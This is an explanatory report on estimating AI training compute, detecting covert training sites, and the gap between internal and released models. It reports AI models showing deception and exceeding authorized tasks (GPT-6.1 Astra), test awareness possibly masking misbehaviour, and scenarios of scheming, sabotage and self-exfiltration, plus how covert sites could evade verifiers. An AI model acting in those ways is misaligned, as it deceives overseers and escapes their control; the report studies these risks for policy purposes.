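Epoch AI tested this method by leaving out models whose training compute is known and estimating it from the other models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3 405B was fairly close, at 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP compared with the true 3.8 × 10^25. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than four times the true 1.0 × 10^24.

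Estimates from test scores assume that the unknown model gained about as much ability per unit of training compute as the known ones. Developers keep finding more efficient methods, so a curve fitted to last year's models tends to overestimate the compute used to train this year's. If efficiency had tripled in between, the estimate would be three times too high. Epoch did not use the method on Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computing for each answer and so may score higher than their training compute would suggest. Most leading models now reason in this way, so the method is poorly suited to them, even though it needs the least information from developers.

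### How wide are the error bands?

Epoch gives each estimate one of three labels, each standing for a 90% confidence interval. The table shows what the labels would mean for an estimate of 10^26 FLOP.

| Label | Error band | Range around 10^26 FLOP | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 | The developer reported the details, or everything except utilisation |
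| Likely | Within 10 times | 10^25 to 10^27 | Something further is unclear, such as the number format |
| Speculative | Within 31 times | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^27 | Plausible ranges for the hardware and the length of the run |

The widest band, for speculative estimates, extends a factor of 31 either way, so its highest value is almost a thousand times its lowest. Epoch's guide gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate because the information about its hardware and training time is second-hand. Epoch's figure for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the band runs from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The whole band for a speculative estimate is under 10^26 FLOP only if the estimate is below about 3 × 10^24.

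These bands allow for missing information but not for false information. An estimate labeled "Confident" can rest entirely on figures the developer supplied, in which case the label means that little can go wrong in the calculation.

Epoch's count also leaves out models that companies keep to themselves. To find models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch reviewed releases from companies with enough chips, the top scores on public tests, and the most-downloaded large models. An unannounced model appears in none of these. By about mid-2025, Epoch had found 33 models above the threshold and could not rule out another 22.

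### Does DeepSeek's account of its training add up?

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published an unusually detailed technical report on its V3 model in December 2024, so outsiders can estimate its training compute in two ways and compare the answers. According to the report, the model has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the full training took 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Counting operations gives:

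6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. Epoch AI, in work on what companies spend on research and training, puts its peak speed at 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At full speed, the chips would have performed:

2.79 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 9.9 × 10^24 operations

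The two results agree if utilisation was about 33%. That is plausible because it falls within both the usual 30–50% for large runs and the 15–35% that Epoch assumes for pretraining in its work on spending.

The agreement is only rough. DeepSeek did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process about twice as fast. Measured against that higher peak, utilisation was only about 17%. The true figure lies between 17% and the earlier figure because the run mixed formats, and either would be believable. DeepSeek could therefore have understated or overstated its chip-hours considerably without an outsider noticing from this calculation.

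Readers could use this calculation to detect a gross misstatement. If DeepSeek had reported 500,000 chip-hours, the chips would have had to run at about 185% of their 16-bit peak, which is impossible, or 92% of their 8-bit peak, which no large run comes near. But a developer that wanted to mislead readers could use the same formulas to choose false figures that are consistent with each other. If it doubled or halved both the tokens and the chip-hours it reported, the calculated utilisation would still be 33%.

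The check shows that DeepSeek's account is consistent, but not that it is true. The parameter count is the best-supported part, because DeepSeek published the weights and anyone can count them and see how many the model uses for each token. The figures for training tokens and chip-hours come only from the company.

By DeepSeek's own account, its total also leaves out earlier research and the experiments it ran to choose the model's design and data. At $2 per chip-hour, the reported hours cost about $5.6 million. This is not the full cost of developing the model, and the excluded work may have cost much more. IBM's figures for its small Granite model, where the final pretraining run accounted for a fifth of the cost, suggest how large such omissions can be.

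### How do outside estimates compare with Anthropic's disclosure?

Developers of leading closed models rarely give outsiders a number to check their estimates against. On December 4, 2026, however, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had used under 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made the same point on social media and added that many of the models used considerably less.

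According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that the total covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. If it had left out reinforcement learning, the figures could have been technically right but misleading. Each figure still covers only a single model and leaves out the experiments behind it.

The best-known earlier estimates of Claude's training compute are Epoch's, which put Claude Sonnet 4 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, both labeled "speculative". Epoch's notes on Opus 4 give a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, with 10^26 in the middle. Anthropic released both models in 2025, so Kaplan's statement doesn't cover them. His statement makes the Opus 4 figure look somewhat high, because later and more capable models apparently needed less compute. But Anthropic's methods improved in the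 meantime, so Opus 4 may have used more compute than some of its successors.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on LessWrong, had made a guess that the disclosure does test. He thought that the Opus 4 series, some of which came out in 2026, used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in pretraining. After the disclosure he revised his assumptions in the same thread, and the counting formula shows what the revision does:

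- before: 6 × 650 billion active parameters × 78 trillion tokens ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP
- after: 6 × 450 billion active parameters × 27 trillion tokens ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Nesov calculated the token counts from ratios of 120 and then 60 tokens per active parameter. Halving that ratio and making the model less than a third smaller reduced the total compute by a factor of four. He had also based his earlier estimate partly on the profit margins he expected Anthropic to make on each answer, which depend on how efficiently it uses its chips. He now thinks he set that efficiency too high. He adjusted the new figure to fit the disclosure, so it doesn't independently support what Kaplan wrote.

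Other published figures were even higher. On November 30, days before Kaplan's article, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks criticized a proposal to apply safety rules to models at or above 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put this cutoff at about a hundredth of what leading models use, which implies roughly 10^27 FLOP for those models. That is at least ten times what most of the 2026 Claude models used, but it may be right for some models at other companies. Epoch estimated in 2025 that xAI had already used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP on Grok 3, and it considered this one of its more precise figures.

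"Most" also allows for larger Claude models. A company's yearly releases include small models as well as flagships, and each counts once. Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models, Anthropic's strongest, having used more than 10^26, and he thinks Opus 5.5 probably exceeded that too. Even if the disclosure is accurate, an outsider therefore learns little from it about the size of the largest run.

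Anthropic had corrected outsiders in this way before. In March, Willison (2025) quoted a note that the writer Ethan Mollick had added to one of his articles, saying Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. That cost allows a rough estimate of compute. If the run cost $30 million at $2 per chip-hour, it used 15 million chip-hours, and H100s at 40% utilisation would have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations. Epoch's figure for the model, 3.4 × 10^25, rests on the same kind of comment from Anthropic, and outside estimates are often less independent of company statements than they look.

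Outsiders cannot confirm the new disclosure either. Anthropic has an interest in it, but that is not a strong reason to doubt the figures. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, notes that laws in California and New York use 10^26 FLOP to define frontier models, and that Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold to 10^25. Evidence that strong models fall below 10^26 supports that argument. If legislators agreed, however, Anthropic would also face stricter rules, so it seems unlikely to have invented the evidence.

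According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks rapid progress in algorithms could let a developer stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it set no limit on the pace of its own research. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning all need it. If he is right, the size of a developer's largest run matters less than it used to, and its total computing capacity may be more useful to watch.

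### What do power, spending and chip sales show?

A company's total computing capacity is easier to estimate than the size of a single training run, because many other businesses know when a company buys chips and electricity on this scale. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates capacity for five leading developers. It gives the results in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed with 8-bit numbers.

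Epoch estimates OpenAI's computing capacity from its electricity use. The company has disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. One gigawatt is about what a large nuclear reactor produces. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips, so Epoch assumes that the chips added each year were the same mix of types that Nvidia sold, allowing up to two quarters for installation. It then divides the power by what each type of chip draws, including its share of the server and other equipment. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

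Spending provides a check on the estimate from power. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and dividing its rate of spending by the price of a chip-hour gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The two methods use different inputs, so their agreement is stronger evidence than the agreement between DeepSeek's own figures. They agree less well for the end of 2024, with estimates of 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

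The evidence about Anthropic is weaker. In a memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Epoch uses this figure but widens the margin of error because it comes from a rival that may be biased. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing that year was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Its spending may be lower relative to its capacity because it pays less for its chips, or because most of its growth came late in the year.

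Epoch estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to serve Anthropic, held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 470,000 H100s. A second Amazon site in Mississippi, which probably also serves Anthropic, had about 200,000 more. Anthropic also rents many Nvidia and Google chips, so a total of over a million is believable, whatever OpenAI's motives were.

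Outsiders can check a building of this size without relying on its owner. Satellite images show when construction starts and how many cooling units stand on the roof or beside the walls. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much power the site can use. Applications for building work, backup generators and grid connections often include the planned power. Epoch uses this kind of evidence in its catalogue of large AI data centres. Outsiders can therefore verify that such a site exists and roughly how large it is, and can estimate how many chips it contains.

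Outsiders cannot tell from any of this which jobs the chips are running, and a single training run is easy to miss in a large fleet. A million H100s at 40% utilisation perform 10^26 operations in about three days, so a run of that size would use less than 1% of the fleet's annual capacity.

Spending is just as uninformative about single runs. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, close to Epoch's assumed price for 2024, a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $140 million. That is 1.4% of the quarter's spending, well inside the margin of error. Outsiders also can't tell how a developer divides its spending between training, experiments and customers unless it publishes the split, as Anthropic has.

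A company's computing capacity limits how much training it can do. If OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 spent a whole year on one training run at 40% utilisation, it would perform about 2 × 10^28 operations. An outsider can therefore dismiss a rumour that OpenAI used those chips to train a model with 10^29 operations in a year, but most questions that regulators or rivals ask are harder to settle.

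### How small a site could train a large model?

A state that wanted to train a model in secret would need far fewer chips than a leading developer has. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, as does an H800, which has the same 16-bit peak speed. A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore need about 29,000 of either chip over that period.

Epoch's guide to estimation also has a formula for power. It multiplies the 700 watts an H100 draws by 1.82 to include the rest of the server, then by 1.08 to include cooling and other uses in an efficient building. For 29,000 chips this comes to about 40 megawatts, or 4% of the power of a one-gigawatt site. The table applies the same calculation to other cases.

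| Training compute | Length of run | H100 chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 100 days | 290,000 | 400 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100 days | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 300 days | 9,800 | 13 MW |
| 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (as in DeepSeek-V3) | 100 days | 960 | 1.3 MW |

An operator willing to wait can use fewer chips, as the third row shows. Newer chips also do more work per watt. By Epoch's figures, an Nvidia GB200 does the work of about two and a half H100s but draws less than one and a half times the power of one H100. With GB200s, the 100-day run would need only about 25 megawatts.

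Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Anyone can watch the largest projects, because their developers announce them and compete over them. A 40-megawatt site attracts far less attention. A one-gigawatt site could complete the same run in about four days between other jobs. Checking what happens inside a site that a state has declared is a separate problem from finding a covert one.

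### How likely is anyone to find a covert site?

Suppose several states agreed to report all their large data centres, and one of them built a hidden site for a training run of 10^26 operations. The others would have four main sources of evidence: pictures, electricity, chips and people.

Satellites pass over the whole country, but analysts have to recognize what they see. From above, a 40-megawatt site could be an ordinary commercial data centre or a medium-sized factory. The operator could also avoid new construction by putting the chips in an existing industrial building. The site would still have to release 40 megawatts of heat, which is hard to hide on a cold night. Looking for heat helps most when analysts already have a reason to check a particular place.

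Electricity records are useful where independent companies run the grid and publish figures. A government that hides a site probably controls its own grid or can pressure its operators. It could also generate the power on site, though this would require fuel deliveries and produce more heat.

Few companies make advanced chips, so counting them looks more promising, but so many have already been sold that the covert site's 29,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to notice. Epoch estimates that Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and 29,000 is about 0.2% of that. The uncertainty range for OpenAI's fleet is 940,000 H100-equivalents wide, more than 30 times what the covert site would need, even though OpenAI discloses its power use.

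AI chips are also spread well beyond a few closely watched companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, and thinks the leading developers together, including the labs inside Google and Meta, probably still use less than half. The rest has many owners, and a verifier would have to account for their chips too.

Verification would get easier over time if states tracked new chips from the factory onwards. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate, chips sold before an agreement would soon be a small share of the total, but they would still be enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

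People may be the weakest point of a covert project. Any of those who buy the chips, wire the building, repair failures or train the model might talk to a journalist, a foreign intelligence service or a friend. The risk of a leak rises with the number of people and the length of the project. It also depends on the country, since an engineer who can change jobs and publish is more likely to speak than one whose family the state can punish.

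Anthropic's disclosure has changed estimates of how much computing a covert project would need. BackslashN calls it bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring computing. The post's example is Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances because verifiers would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, smaller unmonitored clusters could become dangerous much sooner than the plan assumes, and perhaps already are. Another commenter concludes that covert projects would be easier than the plan's designers thought, so a pause could not last as long.

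Nesov is less sure that the news is so bad, arguing that it depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities require. He assumes for the sake of argument that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If newer methods are three times as efficient, a copy would still need 10^26 FLOP, and a model at the level of Fable 5.2 would need more. He also expects Anthropic's next large pretraining run to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. On the earlier figures, that would take 440,000 H100s for 100 days and around 600 megawatts, which is much harder to hide.

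The disagreement depends on whether the frontier keeps moving towards larger training runs. If it does, a hidden 40-megawatt site falls behind, and a verifier can concentrate on large sites. If Kaplan is right that a developer could stay at the frontier with runs below 10^26 operations, the small site is enough for the final run, but it may not be enough for the research that leads up to it. If a covert project had to use four-fifths of its resources for data, experiments and later training, as IBM did, it would need about 200 megawatts for 100 days, or 40 megawatts for well over a year. An agreement that made developers publish their methods, as Plan A would, could save the covert project much of that work.

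No agreement has yet limited training, so nobody has a record of caught and uncaught violators from which to calculate a detection rate. Any probability is a judgement, but a simple calculation shows how much depends on time. If verifiers have a chance p of finding a site in any one year, and the chance stays the same, the probability that they find it within t years is:

1 − (1 − p)^t

Suppose, purely for illustration, that verifiers have a 30% chance of finding a covert site in any given year. They would have about a 9% chance of finding it during a 100-day training run. If construction and preparation brought the total to two years, the chance would rise to 51%, and over four years it would reach 76%. Someone could therefore believe both that covert sites are likely to be found eventually and that a first covert model would probably be finished before then.

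Finding the site after a training run has ended could still stop the next run, and the prospect of exposure might deter a government that values the agreement. But the weights of a finished model fit on a few storage drives, so inspectors who find the chips may not find the model.

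## How far ahead of the released products are the models inside the companies?

Developers that are open about their data centres still keep finished models that outsiders cannot test. At the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a chart of pretraining loss that included some of these models. Outsiders can now compare those models with the ones the two companies sell, if they trust the companies' figures.

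### What do the loss curves show?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's curve on November 22. As Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports, he wanted developers to agree on common limits, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, backed him. The curve ends with GPT-6.2 Astra, which customers can use, and an internal model from November, which they cannot. 机器之心 gives their log-perplexities as 0.761 and 0.732. This measure depends on the probability p that a model gave, at each point in a test text, to the token that actually came next:

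log-perplexity = −(average of ln p)

With natural logarithms, 0.761 corresponds to a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 46.7%, and 0.732 to one of 48.1%. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored 0.904, so the improvement from GPT-6.2 Astra to the internal model is about a fifth as large as the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra.

Cotra and Denain left the internal model out when they fitted their trend to OpenAI's 13 models. At the rate they found for the months since February 2026, OpenAI would need about ten weeks to lower its models' loss by another 0.029, compared with 16 months at the 2022 to 2025 rate. The figures show how well the internal model predicts OpenAI's code, but not what the staff use it for.

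The Anthropic chart that Kaplan published on December 4 includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November. He also gave their scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one number to compare models over time. The table uses the losses and scores that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts. Its article dates Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic released it on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

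| Model | Month in 2026 | Status | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | Released | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | Released | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | Unreleased | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Released | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | Unreleased | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | Released | 0.237 | 179.4 |
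| Internal model | November | Unreleased | 0.225 | 186.3 |

According to Kaplan, the internal model with the lowest loss is the strongest one Anthropic currently deploys internally. It scores 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Between June and November, Anthropic's best released score rose by about two points a month, and at that rate the gap is about three and a half months of progress. The internal models improved faster, by 10.5 points in three months, and at that rate the gap is about two months.

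The September model also scored higher than Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9. So at least 40 days before releasing Fable 5.2, Anthropic already had a better model.

These figures cover only the models that two companies chose to plot. Either company may have others, and Google has not published a comparable curve. Outsiders can test Fable 5.2, though customers may get somewhat lower scores than Anthropic did, because it measured its models in their best internal configuration. If Anthropic releases the November model, outsiders can test that too, but the company may have trained it further by then.

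### Why a lower loss does not always mean a stronger model

The losses in the two charts can't be meaningfully compared, because the companies measured their models on different texts and divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic's losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1 down to 0.225, while OpenAI's are all above 0.7, but this doesn't show that Anthropic is far ahead. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token.

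Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4. Its loss on that token is 1.39. Another model splits the same word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. It has predicted the word equally well, but its loss per token is 0.69. In reply to Davidmanheim's criticism, OpenAI researchers said that adjusting for this difference would not be hard.

Even within one company, the shape of the curve may depend partly on how the company measured it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for GPT-4o's change in how its models divide text. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of text.

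The greater difficulty is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902), but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability scale. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137. Anthropic's August internal model also has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower capability score. An outsider who knew only the losses would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o1 and o3, and the August model above Opus 5.5.

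METR has the same difficulty with the recent acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, reports that the sevenfold estimate ranges from fourfold to tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend. METR expected a similar break in capability measures, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows one.

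In a research note of December 5, three METR researchers suggest an explanation. Models differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and progress in this skill can raise test scores even when the loss barely moves. If OpenAI's models improved mainly in this way before 2026 and mainly in pretraining afterwards, their capability could have risen steadily throughout, so the loss data alone are not enough to tell whether they are now gaining capability faster. METR presents this explanation as a hypothesis and says that it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. It also finds that the loss of Anthropic's models seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than that of OpenAI's.

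The cause of the faster fall is also disputed. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, beginning with a model called Spud in about March. Mowshowitz's reading of the chart fits this account, since he finds that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If gw is right, part of the fall was OpenAI catching up, and the ten-week estimate above may understate the internal model's lead, because a slower underlying rate would mean that the same drop in loss took more work.

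### How long do companies have a model before they release it?

Companies rarely announce when their staff start using a model. Outsiders can sometimes find a date by which the model must have existed, which gives a minimum for how long the company had it before release.

| Model | Earliest dated evidence | Public release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR's conclusions about an early version, September 23 | November 9 | At least 47 days |
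| Anthropic's August internal model | Kaplan's chart | None by December 4 | At least 95 days |
| Anthropic's September internal model | Kaplan's chart | None by December 4 | At least 65 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Press report on internal tests, September 28 | Planned for October, then shelved | Not released |

An unreleased model may never become a product. A developer may train one as an experiment, use it to produce training data, or replace it with a better model before it is ready for customers. The two older Anthropic models may never go on sale, in which case outsiders will be unable to test what Kaplan reported about them.

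*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares the capability index score of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, with those of earlier Claude models, and concludes that Anthropic had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. Until the company announced the model, anyone judging Anthropic by its products would have missed that progress.

Anthropic's staff had clearly used Mythos Preview by the time its system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) came out. According to the card, as METR (2026) noted in July, staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Four of 18 people surveyed also thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic urges caution about the productivity figure in the card, and METR finds the survey hard to turn into a measure of how much AI speeds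 up research. Fable 5, which followed in June, has the same pretraining loss as Mythos Preview.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the launch, Reuters reported on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

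The tests before release kept a model that OpenAI considered unfit from reaching customers. But outsiders learned about the problem from the company and a newspaper, and could not examine the model's behaviour themselves. They also cannot tell from a decision not to sell a model whether the company deletes the weights, keeps them or lets its researchers keep using them.

### What did Anthropic measure in September?

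The danger from an internal model depends on how capable it is and how people use it. One company might run a new model only in isolated tests, while another lets thousands of copies edit the company's training code. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed three measurements that would help the public tell such companies apart, and published a snapshot of its own figures for each.

The most ambitious measure is the share of Anthropic's AI research that is done by AI. In an earlier article, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that it was delegating a growing share of the work to AI but had not reached recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. A rising share would show outsiders how quickly the company was approaching that point.

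The share is hard to define, however. Anthropic has reported that Mythos increased the amount of code its staff merged eightfold, twice the productivity gain the staff estimated. METR cautions that more code does not translate directly into more research. A company could count lines of code, completed tasks, hours saved or important ideas, and get a different answer each time. Outsiders would need to know the definition before comparing two companies, or one company's figures from different years.

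Another measurement is how well people can oversee and stop the actions AI agents take on Anthropic's systems. Agents are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, such as running experiments. This measurement is the most directly relevant to the risk of losing control, because an agent that does most of a company's research under close supervision may be safer than one that does less of it unsupervised.

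The last of these figures shows how Anthropic divides its computing power, which outsiders cannot work out for themselves. If a developer moved chips from serving customers to research, outsiders might see the shift in such figures long before they saw the resulting model.

Anthropic says it would expect the numbers to change if developers agreed to slow down together. It also plans to let several outside organizations monitor the numbers, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Until those organizations publish their own results, the public is relying on Anthropic for both the numbers and the way it calculated them.

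### Why does the gap matter?

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that a powerful AI model has its dangerous abilities before release, that these can harm people who never use it, and that tests timed for release come too late to prevent this harm. METR therefore thinks powerful AI is not comparable to cars, toys and medical devices, which regulators have companies test before sale because the main risk is to the user.

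The first premise is hard to dispute, since releasing a model does not make it more capable. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be. If OpenAI's loss kept falling at its recent rate, an internal model would reach that range between February and late March 2027. Outsiders would not learn what that model could do until OpenAI released or described it.

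Theft is the simplest of the harms the second premise covers, because it requires no bad intentions inside the company and no misbehaviour by the model. A company can switch off a public service or tell its staff to stop using a model, but thieves can take the weights for as long as they exist. METR therefore considers training less reversible than public or internal use. Thieves can steal the weights of a released model too, but by then other people have had a chance to study what it can do and prepare for it.

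METR also warns that employees could misuse an internal model for ideological or practical reasons, and doubts that society wants a few people to decide in secret how to use a very powerful system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, examines a related risk, though it leaves misuse in general outside its scope. A company whose internal AI greatly sped up its own research could gain economic and political power without outsiders noticing, and eventually disrupt democratic institutions. The report notes that the internal version of a model may have different safeguards and permissions from the public one. It also acknowledges that very little is publicly known about internal deployment, so outsiders cannot tell how close any company is to that outcome.

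Loss of control is the most serious possibility and the hardest to assess. METR describes AI agents that pursue goals nobody intended, sabotage research, copy their own weights to outside computers or persuade people to help them. Some of this could happen during training. Stix and colleagues focus on models that hide such goals, which they call scheming. A scheming model used to build or check later models could pass its goals on to them and gain access to more of the company's resources.

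Evidence from Anthropic suggests that a stronger model is not necessarily more dangerous. Kaplan compared four models that had the same later training, using an automated audit in which a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. Scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and outside observers can infer little from it about internal models that developers train in other ways.

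The third premise holds if a company uses a model widely before testing it for dangerous abilities. METR accepts that testing before release prevents many harms, but it also recommends testing before widespread internal use, along with better security and monitoring. Stix and colleagues want companies to check a model for scheming before they start using it. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recently suggested a cooling-off period of some days, during which a company would assess the risks of a newly trained frontier model before using it for capability research. Measures like these would reduce the danger even if they didn't shorten the public's wait for the product.

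METR adds that people can protect themselves better if they know what AI can do. For example, people who know that a model can produce convincing photographs of events that never happened can treat images with suspicion, even if they have never used the model.

### What are the objections?

Competition limits how long a company can hold a model back. Customers can move to a rival within days, and an unreleased model earns nothing to cover the high cost of training it. Anthropic's gap of two to three and a half months and its release of three Fable models between June and November are both consistent with this pressure.

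Stix and colleagues expect the pressure to release models to weaken. If an AI system can do the work of scarce and expensive researchers, a company may gain more by using it to improve the next model than by selling it. Keeping the system internal also avoids showing rivals what the company has. Which incentive is stronger depends on how much a model contributes to research compared with what customers would pay for it. Even if the delay before release stays at, say, three months, the difference in ability between internal and released models doubles when models improve twice as fast.

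Early disclosure can also help competitors, who learn that a large improvement is possible and may work out where to look for it. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses despite this concern, while Anthropic had most of the key evidence removed from METR's assessment of its research. METR concedes in its argument about internal models that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against thieves. It asks companies to disclose dangerous capabilities responsibly and explain how they decide whether to continue, but not to publish everything or announce each new ability immediately. The disclosures it asks for would help competitors much less than a training method would.

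Some people also doubt that internal models are speeding up research enough to justify the alarm. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that Google DeepMind had found no significant acceleration in its own progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This is evidence against a runaway process at one leading company, though it too comes from the company. But in an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

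The estimates for Anthropic are higher. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the increase. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may instead have gained the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025.

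If nostalgebraist is right, recursive self-improvement and the concentration of power that Stix and colleagues fear may both be further away than the estimate for Anthropic suggests. The case for protecting internal models from theft and misuse would not change, because it depends on what the models can already do.

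## What must developers disclose by law before a model is released?

Developers have to tell the public very little about a model before they release it. Most disclosure duties in Europe, the United States and China start when a company offers the model to other people. The European Union also requires developers to notify officials of very large training runs. California requires large developers to send officials confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and New York and Illinois will soon do the same.

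| Stage | EU | California | New York (from 2027) | Illinois (from 2027) | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Notice to the Commission at 10^25 FLOP | No filing | Registration of the company | Registration of the company | No filing |
| Internal use | Disputed | Confidential risk summaries, usually every three months | As in California | As in California | No filing |
| Release | Public summary of training data; detailed report to the Commission on the largest models | Public report on the model | As in California | As in California | Security assessment and filing with the regulator |
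| Serious incident | Report to the Commission | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours | Report of illegal content |
| Outside check | Commission can request documents | None | None | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Regulator can inspect |

### The European Union

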